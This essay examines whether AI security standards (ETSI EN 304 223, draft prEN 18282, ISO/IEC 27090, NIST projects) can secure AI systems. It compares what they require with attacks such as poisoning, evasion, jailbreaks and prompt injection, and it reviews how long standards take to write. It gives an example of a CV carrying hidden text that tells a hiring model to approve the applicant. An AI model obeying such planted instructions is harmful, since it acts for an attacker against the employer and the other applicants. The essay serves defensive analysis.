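# Whether Technical Standards Alone Can Secure AI Systems

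## What AI security standards are, and why some say they are not enough

AI security standards are published documents that set requirements or give guidance for protecting AI systems against deliberate attack. Committees of engineers, company staff and officials write them in recognised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts. The main ones have appeared since 2023, and lawmakers, auditors and buyers are starting to rely on them.

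Under a standards-first approach, a government or company relies mainly on compliance with technical standards to secure AI systems. Critics object that standards are published late, are too rigid and leave systems open to too many attacks. Defenders answer that without an agreed standard, nobody can audit an AI system, compare two suppliers or write a usable security clause into a contract.

### Four kinds of standard

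*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU law that governs standard-setting, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application, with which compliance is not compulsory". A company's own security policy does not meet this definition because no recognised body has adopted it. A standard gains force when a law refers to it or a customer insists on it.

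Some standards apply to an organisation rather than to its individual products. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts this management-system standard sets up policies, objectives and processes for the responsible use of AI, then repeatedly reviews and improves them. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A company can therefore fully meet ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone establishing whether its customer-service chatbot resists a particular attack.

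Baseline requirements deal more directly with the AI system itself. In December 2025, ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It contains thirteen principles that run from design to disposal, each broken into short provisions. A provision with "shall" is a requirement and one with "should" is a recommendation, so operators *shall* log what users and the system do, while they *should* hire independent security testers. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, traces the standard to joint guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies and to a UK government code of practice.

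Guidance is looser because it sets no requirements to pass or fail, though a security team can still learn and borrow from it. For example, the stated scope of ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is to give organisations information about security threats specific to AI systems and describe how to detect and mitigate them (ISO/IEC, 2026).

A harmonised standard has a legal effect that the others lack. The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write it in support of a particular EU law, and sets a deadline. If the finished text satisfies the law's requirements, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which the European Union (2012) calls a presumption of conformity. The example for AI security is the draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's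 *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026. It supports Article 15(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which covers cybersecurity. ETSI's baseline is also a European standard, but the Commission did not request it under the AI Act, and following it does not create this presumption.

### Audits, certificates and self-assessment

Someone has to check whether a supplier has met a standard's requirements. This is called conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It matters who does the checking. If a hospital wants to buy an AI system for sorting X-rays, the supplier can check its own product and vouch for it, which is called a declaration. The hospital can also send its own staff to check. If an independent body checks the product and issues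 a written assurance, that is certification. Accreditation attests that the certifying body is itself competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and its public page *Conformity assessment* refers readers to outside certification bodies.

An audit is one method of checking. The auditor gathers information and judges objectively how far the subject meets the requirements, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary says someone must define before the audit starts. This matters for AI because an auditor with a detailed checklist will pass a system that is vulnerable to an attack not on the list. More general requirements can cover unlisted attacks. ETSI, for instance, requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks in general, but an auditor then has to decide how much resistance is enough.

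The assurance a certificate conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", according to ISO/IEC, and it stays valid only through repeated checks, known as surveillance. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 examines the management system. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, any organisation that wants the certificate has to implement the standard's clauses on matters such as leadership and organisational context.

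The EU's AI Act gives some companies a practical reason to follow voluntary standards, because doing so can spare them an outside examination. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of Germany's national accreditation body, maps the checks that the Act prescribes for high-risk systems. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists by name, including education and employment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. AI inside products such as machinery or medical devices mostly goes through the procedures in those products' own laws. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" where those exist. Otherwise a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, must examine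 the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

### How a norm differs from a standard

A security norm is a shared expectation of how to act securely. For example, researchers who find a flaw in a program generally warn its maker before they tell the public. Nobody needs to draft a norm or vote on it, and it can change as quickly as people's habits do. Security norms often end up in standards. ETSI's baseline standard now requires developers and operators of AI systems to publish a policy for receiving warnings about flaws.

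Norms are quicker to agree on and change than standards, but they tend to be less precise. Two companies can both say they "test thoroughly" and mean quite different things, and an auditor has no definite requirement to check either against. The proposals at issue in AI security mostly concern adaptive security norms, which require an organisation to keep checking, testing and updating its defences, as well as meeting any fixed list of requirements. A standard can also impose this kind of duty. ETSI requires organisations to review their AI security training regularly and to update it, for instance when substantial new threats emerge. Norms and standards differ mainly in how people agree on them and change them, and much less in what they require.

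### The attacks, and why a patch may not close them

Attackers can target an AI system while its developer is building it. In data poisoning, they add malicious examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In model poisoning, they tamper with a ready-made component that the developer then builds on.

Other attacks target the finished system. Evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. Prompt injection hides instructions in text or data that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model past its guardrails, which are the filters, rules and trained refusals meant to keep it within its operator's policy. In model theft, the attacker copies the model, either by stealing its files or by asking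 it many questions and reconstructing it from the answers.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap in practice. CEN-CENELEC's draft distinguishes *indirect* prompt injection, where the instructions sit in a document or web page, from *direct* prompt injection, where the attacker types them into the system. Many jailbreaks would also count as direct prompt injection.

An ordinary software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and the maker can release a patch that fixes it for everyone who installs it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on AI instead to the statistical and data-based nature of machine learning. A model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, so there is often no faulty line to correct.

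*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent the older attack, called SQL injection, by building the query so that the database never treats the user's input as a command. A large language model has no such separation, because it takes in the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's system passes each CV to a model for scoring, and one candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application, the model may well approve it. Blocking known phrases helps little, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. David C, the technical director at the centre who wrote the post, thinks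 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should instead limit how much damage an attack can do.

Poisoning is also hard to fix. ETSI expects that if developers discover poisoned data at all, they will do so after training, when the model is already damaged. The baseline requires security updates only "where possible", and contingency plans for cases where developers cannot provide an update.

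The contrast has limits, because AI systems also run on ordinary servers and code, whose bugs can be patched. CEN-CENELEC leaves that work to conventional security standards. Having a fix also does little unless people apply it. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk, and better defaults followed only after a decade of breaches. Standards seem well suited to getting such well-known but neglected defences applied. David C is pessimistic about prompt injection but still aligns the post's advice with an earlier edition of ETSI's baseline.

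### Wylde's case against relying on standards alone

Allison Wylde, a researcher at Cardiff University and Glasgow Caledonian University, gave an early statement of the critics' position in *New Norms for AI* (2023). The paper starts from the puzzle that, in spring 2023, prominent figures in the industry were calling for a six-month halt to AI development while organisations, some of them in the same industry, kept deploying it. If organisations were going to keep using AI, somebody had to manage its security, and many people preferred to do that through standards.

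Wylde grants that standards can provide common definitions, transparency and grounds for trust. But they take time to develop, and may be redundant by the time they appear if the technology has moved on. Security work needs immediate verification and monitoring. Standards may also reduce flexibility and innovation.

In the research that Wylde draws on, people come to trust something by first forming a favourable view of it, then assessing it, and only then accepting the risk of relying on it. Users of AI seem to skip the assessment. Wylde therefore recommends zero trust, the security principle that no user, device or program is trusted by default and every request for access is checked. Organisations already use it in ordinary cyber security, so they could extend it to AI without waiting for a standards committee. Wylde wants zero trust to be a norm alongside standards.

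The article is thin evidence. It is four pages long, describes itself as conceptual and contains no data. It gives no example of a standard that came too late or of an attacker breaking a compliant system, and it mentions none of the attacks described above. Its central claim is that standards on their own "may not provide sufficient capability and flexibility". It gives some reasoning about flexibility, based on drafting time, but almost none about capability. Zero trust is also a somewhat odd choice for the quick, informal alternative, because Wylde's references include a 2020 NIST publication that had already made the principle official guidance.

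Still, the article is useful because of its timing. It appeared in September 2023, three months before ISO/IEC 42001 and more than two years before EN 304 223, so Wylde was in effect predicting how such standards would turn out, and enough of them now exist to check those predictions.

### Three claims to test

The dispute contains three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Some critics say standards cannot change as fast as AI systems and attacks do, a problem called the flexibility gap. One way to test this is to compare how long a standard takes to write and revise with how quickly attacks change. ISO/IEC 27090 looks like a bad case. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a practitioner's complaint about ISO's slow processes, says that work on the standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and that it was not published until October 2026. It attributes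 the delay to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on something worthwhile. That agreement also gives a standard its authority. Checking whether systems meet a standard can lag too. ETSI (2026), announcing a method for continuous assessment, conceded that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for AI systems that keep changing.

Some critics argue that compliance does not stop the attacks that matter. This capability gap could persist even if every standard were up to date. CEN-CENELEC's draft disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied the safeguards a standard requires, known as controls. These statements do not prove the critics right, because no security measure stops everything. The critics need to show that determined attackers regularly get through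 the recommended defences, or that organisations that follow standards suffer about as many serious breaches as those that do not.

Defenders of shared standards claim that they are still needed for audit and purchasing, which can be true even if both of the other claims are. A standard that stops few attacks might still let a hospital compare two suppliers on the same terms. An audit by definition needs requirements fixed in advance, which lends the defenders some support, but a regulation or a private contract can fix requirements too. Their claim would be stronger with evidence that auditors, buyers and insurers do their work noticeably worse when each has to write a separate list of requirements.

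## What the texts of the standards require and leave out

Reading the standards can settle part of the dispute over them. If critics are right that compliant systems can remain open to serious attacks, the texts should have some visible gaps, either attacks that no requirement covers or requirements so loose that nobody could fail them. The three main texts in late 2026 are CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, ETSI's baseline standard EN 304 223 and the guidance document ISO/IEC 27090.

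### The European draft, step by step

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 is mainly for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as a tool for ranking job applicants. It sets out a procedure for the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

The company first establishes how and where people will use the tool, and lists the assets that need protection, such as the model and its training data. For the ranking tool, it would matter who can upload a CV and whether the model keeps learning from recruiters' decisions. The draft's only binding annex deals with these AI-specific assets. The other annexes give advice or background.

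Next the company identifies weaknesses in the system and threats that could exploit them, and links both to possible countermeasures. For example, the ranking tool is vulnerable to prompt injection, and the threat is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The company then assesses the risk, which CEN-CENELEC defines as a combination of how probable an incident is and how much loss or disruption it would cause. The company also decides at this stage which risks to accept.

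The longest part of the draft is about choosing measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality (such as extracting training data or a system's hidden instructions) and flaws in the model. It has separate provisions on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these five classes of problem. With poisoned data, for example, a company might vet its sources, watch for odd behaviour, take the model out of service and retrain it on clean data. CEN-CENELEC uses "control" more narrowly than is usual in security standards, to mean measures that contain the consequences of an attack over time, such as limiting what the ranking tool can do without a recruiter's approval.

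Then the company tests the system. The draft has headings for tests of confidentiality and of resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and exploitation of the model, and for red-teaming, where testers act as attackers. It also covers the events in a system's life that trigger testing, the acceptance criteria (the conditions for passing), and the assumptions testers make about what an attacker knows. Those assumptions matter a lot, because a filter that stops testers who do not know how it works can still fail against an attacker who does. Finally, the company documents each step, from the circumstances to the tests, and the instructions for using the system.

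### Generative models and the provider's judgement

The draft covers generative models, which produce text, images or other content, only briefly. The five classes take up about eleven pages and have 26 subheadings in the contents list. "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)" is a single entry with no subheadings, which starts on page 35 and is followed by the next clause on page 36. None of the headings on testing mentions generative models or prompt injection.

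The imbalance comes partly from the law. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which the draft supports, lists the same five classes and does not mention prompt injection. Page counts also somewhat understate the draft's coverage of prompt injection. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and it defines evasion broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A CV with hidden instructions would fit that definition, so a careful company could deal with prompt injection under evasion. But it might not find much specific help there, because CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example, the usual tool of evasion, as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes an altered stop sign better than a paragraph of hidden text.

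The draft also leaves much to the provider's judgment. CEN-CENELEC asks for an "appropriate" level of security and accepts that some techniques will be immature or unavailable for some systems. If a provider cannot reasonably attain a technique, it can use something else and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The company with the ranking tool might argue that no filter reliably catches hidden instructions, and have a recruiter read a sample of the highest-ranked CVs instead.

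The alternative might well be the better safeguard, or it might be an excuse for doing less. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems under the AI Act, so the company that chose the alternative would also be the first to judge it. The draft's stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the subclause on acceptance criteria shares page 39 with four other headings, which leaves little room for a separate threshold for each attack.

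### What ETSI demands and what it only recommends

ETSI's baseline is broader and covers AI systems in general, including generative ones, but it is not meant for academics who build systems purely for research. Its thirteen principles contain 72 provisions, of which 49 include a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations.

ETSI only recommends some measures that one would expect to be compulsory. Operators must keep logs, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse them for signs of a breach. An operator could therefore log a successful attack, never look at the log and still meet the logging requirement. Developers must test a system before they release it, but ETSI only recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

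Prompt injection appears by name only in ETSI's introduction, but several of the requirements apply to it. Systems must withstand adversarial attacks, a term ETSI defines broadly enough to include prompt injection, and developers and operators must check and clean inputs. The most useful requirement is probably that an AI system connected to other systems may have only the access its function needs. If a recruiting tool can read CVs but cannot send job offers, an applicant who fools it can do only limited damage. David C recommends this kind of limit.

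ETSI also lets organisations decide how much protection is enough. Operators choose safeguards based on cost and other considerations, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". Two companies that run the same chatbot could therefore both comply while protecting it to very different degrees. Auditors do have some guidance from two companion ETSI documents, one with examples of implementation and one on how to evaluate a system against the baseline.

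### The threats in ISO/IEC 27090, and those it omits

ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to a catalogue of attacks. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a description on the specialist site ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats and gives each about a page of advice. The threats include prompt injection, poisoning, evasion, model theft and attempts to infer a model's training data. One clause deals with how mitigations interact, which is useful because a defence against one attack can make another easier.

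According to ISO27001security, the guidance concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. It largely disregards accidents such as bugs, design flaws and power problems, as well as insiders at the organisations that develop and use AI. It covers threats to the owner of an AI system, so it does not deal with hackers and spammers who use AI against other people. It also leaves out attacks by one AI system on another.

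The gap on insiders looks the most serious, since an employee with access to the training data can poison it more easily than an outsider can. General security standards do cover staff access, so a company that also follows one would have some protection. The exclusion of AI attackers may matter less than it seems, because poisoned data does the same harm whether a person or a machine wrote it. But an automated attacker can make far more attempts, and a defence that works against a few may fail against thousands.

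ISO/IEC 27090 lists prompt injection as a separate threat, but it is only guidance. The draft prEN 18282, which would carry legal weight, has no separate heading for prompt injection.

### NIST's unfinished work

In the United States, NIST is working on two documents about AI security and had finished neither by late 2026. One project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. The project's page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers ordinary AI and does not indicate how capable a system is.

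NIST plans five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as answering questions. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST's annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. It listed no draft for assistants or agents, the systems most open to prompt injection.

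The other project is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI and the use of AI in defence. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. It held working sessions in April and May, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". One of the main themes at a workshop in January was whether the Profile would stay stable over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Workshop Summary Report*, 2026).

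NIST has moved faster in describing attacks. In November 2026, it asked for comments on a new draft of its catalogue of attacks on AI, this time focused on agents (NIST, 2026).

### How far general security standards go

Both NIST projects assume that general security measures, suitably adapted, will protect AI systems. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), a report for the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, by Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, gives some support to this assumption. They reviewed existing and planned standards and concluded that general ones can reduce some of the risks to AI, provided that organisations get guidance on how to apply them. Their main example for security was ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. They reasoned that because AI is essentially software, security measures for software also apply to it.

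Bezombes and colleagues also found that the right measures depend on an analysis of each system, and that some aspects of AI security were hard to standardise fully because they were still at the research stage. Existing standards did not seem to cover the traceability of data and AI components (a record of where they came from and what happened to them) or to offer metrics for robustness, meaning how well a system holds up. They also noted a lack of standards on the skills and tools of the people who carry out conformity assessments, and expected some gaps to become apparent only as AI advanced.

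### What remains open after perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for gaps in three American security standards by assuming that an organisation follows each one to the letter and asking what could still go wrong. The standards, none of which concerns AI, were the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax data, the payment card industry's data security standard, and one of the standards that protect the electricity grid.

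At least three researchers read each standard line by line and logged anything that could weaken security if an organisation implemented the standard as written. They kept only the issues they all agreed on. They also measured how consistently they had found the same issues independently, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored about 0.8 on all three standards, which is high. In total they identified 148 issues.

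The tax standard came out worst, with 81 issues across 309 controls. The researchers rated two of the issues as extremely high risk and 13 as high risk. In 37 cases, they thought that following the text could lead to a data breach. For instance, the standard describes how technicians should restore a system from a backup after an attack, but does not require them to check the backup first, so they might restore the attacker's access too. Another rule calls for a review of access policy after any "significant change", but does not define the term or make anyone responsible for the review.

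Four outside experts then assessed 49 of the 148 issues. Two worked for New York City's cyber security agency, one had co-written the grid framework, and one sat on the payment card standards council. They confirmed 36 issues, called 10 plausible and rejected three. To confirm an issue, an expert had to have seen security problems associated with it or be able to observe its consequences in a real organisation. Their judgments are good evidence because people who work in compliance have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own standards.

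The study does not show that attackers exploited the gaps. The researchers chose mostly high-risk issues for the experts to assess, so the 73 per cent confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99 issues. On the tax standard, the New York experts agreed with the researchers about how severe the issues were but thought them less likely to cause trouble.

Stevens and colleagues read each standard literally and on its own, without considering other documents that an organisation might also follow. A defender of standards could question both assumptions. The literal reading is fairly realistic, because all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, even though NIST insists that nobody should use compliance programmes that way.

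The assumption that organisations do nothing extra is weaker. New York City rejected two of the issues because it already did more than the tax standard required, such as encrypting entire tax records. It also had a system that raised an alert whenever a new device joined the network, which dealt with another gap. A follow-up study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), describes organisations in essential services that add their own security measures to fill gaps in mandatory programmes. A gap in a standard therefore leaves a gap in security only at organisations that do no more than the standard requires.

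According to the conference slides for *Compliance Cautions*, the payment card council changed its standard based on the researchers' findings, but the tax authority ignored all their calls and emails.

### The same method applied to AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies this method to AI. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers audited three frameworks line by line, and four industry experts checked the findings. The frameworks were NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0; ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI; and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator. The researchers found 136 security concerns and agreed with one another even more closely than Stevens's team had, with scores from 0.84 to 0.90.

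The study's main innovation is to turn the concerns into numbers. Each concern gets a probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and a severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and the two together give a risk score. The researchers then work out how much each type of fault contributes to a framework's total:

root cause score = risk scores of all concerns with that cause ÷ risk scores of all concerns

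About a third of ALTAI's measured risk comes from under-defined processes, meaning instructions that lack necessary detail (average score 0.33). For the NIST framework and the ICO toolkit, the study attributes much of the risk to insufficient guidance on implementation (average score 0.25).

The researchers found that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 per cent of the identified risks unaddressed, and that the ICO toolkit leaves 80 per cent of its high-risk concerns unresolved. These figures are less exact than they look, because every probability and severity is the researchers' judgement. The percentages are also shares of the problems the researchers found in the text, so they do not indicate what proportion of real attacks would succeed. The decimals in 69.23 per cent add nothing, since 9 out of 13, or 18 out of 26, gives the same figure.

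One obvious objection is that nobody wrote these frameworks as security standards. The study concedes this for ALTAI and the ICO toolkit, which aim at trustworthy AI and the protection of people's rights. It argues that many organisations use such frameworks as security guides anyway, but it cites other publications for this and does not measure how common the practice is. If they do, the fault lies largely with the organisations for choosing the wrong document. It is fairer to criticise the NIST framework, which covers AI risk in general, but its text is also changing. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December.

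### Which criticisms still apply in 2026

The study's criticisms are more interesting when applied to texts that were written for security. The broadest, that the frameworks do not systematically cover attacks specific to AI, no longer applies. CEN-CENELEC organises its draft around such attacks, ISO/IEC 27090 describes a dozen or more, and ETSI tells developers to consider several of them when analysing threats.

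The study also found that the older frameworks were weak on components from other suppliers, a weakness ETSI has addressed in large part. Developers and operators must assess the security risks of any external component and rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Developers must also supply cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that let a recipient check that nobody has altered a file. ETSI also requires documentation of where public training data came from, which covers a good part of the traceability that Bezombes and colleagues found missing in 2023. An operator may still use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it justifies the decision in writing, assesses the risk and adds safeguards.

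Under-defined processes are still a problem. Stevens and colleagues objected to ten places where the payment card standard required an action but gave no timeline. None of ETSI's 72 provisions sets a deadline in days or months. For example, ETSI does not specify how soon a developer must provide an update after learning of a serious weakness.

Some of ETSI's wording is also as vague as the tax standard's. The tax authority did not define a "significant change", and ETSI does not define a "major" update, so a developer that wants to avoid retesting can call its update minor. ETSI is clearer about responsibility, since most of its provisions name the developer, the operator or the "data custodian", who controls the data, as the party that has to act.

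A few requirements would be hard to enforce. ETSI requires organisations to make all staff keep up with the latest AI security threats. An auditor can confirm that a company sends out a bulletin, but can hardly check that every employee has absorbed it. Another requirement, that operators tell a system's users about any threat developers cannot resolve, might help attackers. That rule is sensible when the users are a hospital's own staff, but the users of a public chatbot include people who want to break it.

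The most important omission is a measure of robustness. ETSI's baseline does not specify how many attacks a system must withstand or how strong those attacks should be. A buyer who learns that a system complies therefore knows that the developer has considered attacks and tested for them, but not how often an attack would succeed. CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves the provider to identify the relevant attacks and design the tests.

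More detail would fix many of these faults, but detailed rules can go wrong too. The tax standard clearly required passwords to expire after a set period. By the time of the audit, research had shown that such rules encourage people to write their new passwords down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues concluded that the rule forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made without it. A standard that prescribed a particular filter against prompt injection, or a pass mark on a fixed set of test attacks, could have the same problem once attackers changed their methods.

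## How long standards take, and how fast AI and attacks change

An outdated rule does more damage the longer a standards body takes to replace it. The argument for a flexibility gap therefore depends partly on how long these bodies take to write, circulate and publish standards.

| Text | Start | Draft open for comment | Publication | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2022 | April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | about four years |
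| prEN 18282 | 5 November 2024 | 7 May 2026 | forecast for 12 January 2027 | about 26 months, if the forecast holds |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 31 January 2025, as a UK code of practice | September 2025 | adopted 8 December 2025 | about ten months |

The start dates are not strictly comparable. ETSI took over a text that the British government had already written. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, dates the start of prEN 18282 to 5 November 2024, although the page for DIN's *prEN 18282* gives 2 October. The European Commission had asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, according to Amirifar and Collot's *Bridging legislation and innovation*, and the draft reached the public three years after that request. Part of that wait is understandable, since the EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024.

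The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, also went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment, more than eight months late. Its catalogue entry gives a due date of 27 August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC sent it on 7 May 2026. In Germany, DIN took comments from 15 May to 15 July. The text is still a draft, and according to its first page, it must not be referred to as a European Standard.

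### Why agreement takes years

An ISO standard begins as a proposal, which national standards bodies vote to accept. A working group of experts then writes drafts until one is ready for the wider committee to study. According to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2025), once the committee reaches consensus on its draft, ISO circulates an enquiry draft to all its national members, and at least 75 per cent of those voting must approve it. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold.

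ISO/IEC 27090 spent very different amounts of time at each of these steps. The working group started in 2022, according to ISO27001security, and ISO closed the vote on the committee draft on 21 March 2024. The enquiry draft followed 13 months later, when Britain's national body, BSI, issued it as *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025) on 16 April 2025. ISO closed the enquiry vote about twelve weeks later, on 10 July. The text had reached the final-draft stage by February 2026, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS*, and the standard came out in October, 15 months after the enquiry closed.

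So voting takes little of the time, and writing and resolving comments take most of it. Each national body can object to any clause, and the experts must accept, reject or rework each suggestion. A change that satisfies one country may bring an objection from another. Such negotiation can also decide how the scope is worded. At the committee stage, ISO described the document as guidance on security threats "and failures" in AI systems. By publication, the committee had replaced "failures" with "compromises", which fits the standard's narrow focus on deliberate attacks.

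Four years is not unusual. ISO standards normally take three years or more, according to ISO27001security. European standards can take longer, even for products that change less than AI does. The revision of the EU's cement standard, for example, has gone on for over a decade, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith.

The committee behind the AI Act standards, JTC 21, must also satisfy an unusual number of people. The national bodies of 34 countries are members of CEN and CENELEC. Another 17 organisations, including a trade union confederation and a network of equality bodies, have partner or liaison status in the committee, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* in the newsletter adamleonsmith. The newsletter attributes the delays partly to this breadth and a shortage of resources, but also to the Commission's request, which covers areas with no established state of the art.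 That last cause is the hardest to remove, because shortening voting periods would not help a committee agree on a reliable defence against prompt injection if nobody has one.

### ETSI's quicker route

The British government published its voluntary code of practice on 31 January 2025, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025). ETSI turned it into a technical specification, a less formal kind of ETSI document, in less than eleven weeks. It completed the specification on 15 April and published it as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). In September it put forward a draft European Standard. ETSI combined the enquiry and the formal vote, which CEN and CENELEC normally hold one after the other. The enquiry closed on 30 November, and ETSI adopted the standard eight days later.

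This is a good counterexample to the claim that standards must take years, but with two qualifications. Much of the thinking was already done, because the code drew on guidelines that the British and American cyber security agencies had issued in 2023. Getting from that first guidance to a European Standard took about two years. The September draft and the December standard also contain the same thirteen principles and are both sixteen pages long, which suggests that there was little to dispute during the enquiry.

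The other qualification is that ETSI describes its principles as "high-level". People agree more easily on a duty to test a system than on how many attacks the system must survive. ETSI's baseline sets no such number, which probably helped ETSI finish it quickly. More people would have disputed the wording if the text had had legal effect under the AI Act.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the AI Act standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what their technical boards decided at a meeting on 14–16 October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see them for information and final comments. If a draft did well at enquiry, it would skip the formal vote. The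 committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

*European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports strong opposition among the specialists doing the work, some of whom thought the decision broke the standards bodies' internal rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports warnings from several committee members that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

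CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every national member could still vote and comment at enquiry. This partly answers the complaint, since a country that dislikes a draft can still vote against it. But it is less help to a country that supports most of a draft and has found a flaw in it. The committee would normally try to fix the flaw before publication, whereas the shortcut has it publish first.

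That order matters for security. If a national body points out that prEN 18282 has only a short entry on generative models, but the draft passes anyway and skips the formal vote, providers could follow a standard with a known gap and still be presumed to comply with the law, at least until the next version. It is unclear whether this will happen. CMS says the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and does not mention security. The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first AI Act standard to reach enquiry, in October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC still held a formal vote on it, which closed in June 2026.

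### How late standards unsettled the AI Act

The EU had planned for the standards to be ready in August 2025. Companies would then have had a year to adopt them before the Act's requirements took effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring. For AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, they would have had two years. The standards slipped to 2026, so companies lost the year they would have had to prepare for the listed uses.

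Companies can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, but adamleonsmith expects this to cost more and take more work. The newsletter's example is the EU's radio equipment law, which also has cyber security requirements. Until the EU harmonised the matching standards in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products.

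This put pressure on the law's deadlines. On 13 November 2025, CMS still saw no firm sign of a broad delay. Six days later, the Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package proposed delaying the high-risk requirements until standards or other support were ready, with final dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the member states then had to agree on the change.

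A delay like this is awkward for a standards-first approach because it would also postpone the Act's duty to protect high-risk systems against attack. If a hiring tool's provider gets 16 more months because a committee is late, it has no binding duty to deal with data poisoning during that time. Companies would get clearer rules, but job applicants would wait longer for protection.

### How fast attacks improved in 2026

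There is no comparably clear timeline for attacks, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured one kind of progress. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model try to break in and take over without human help.

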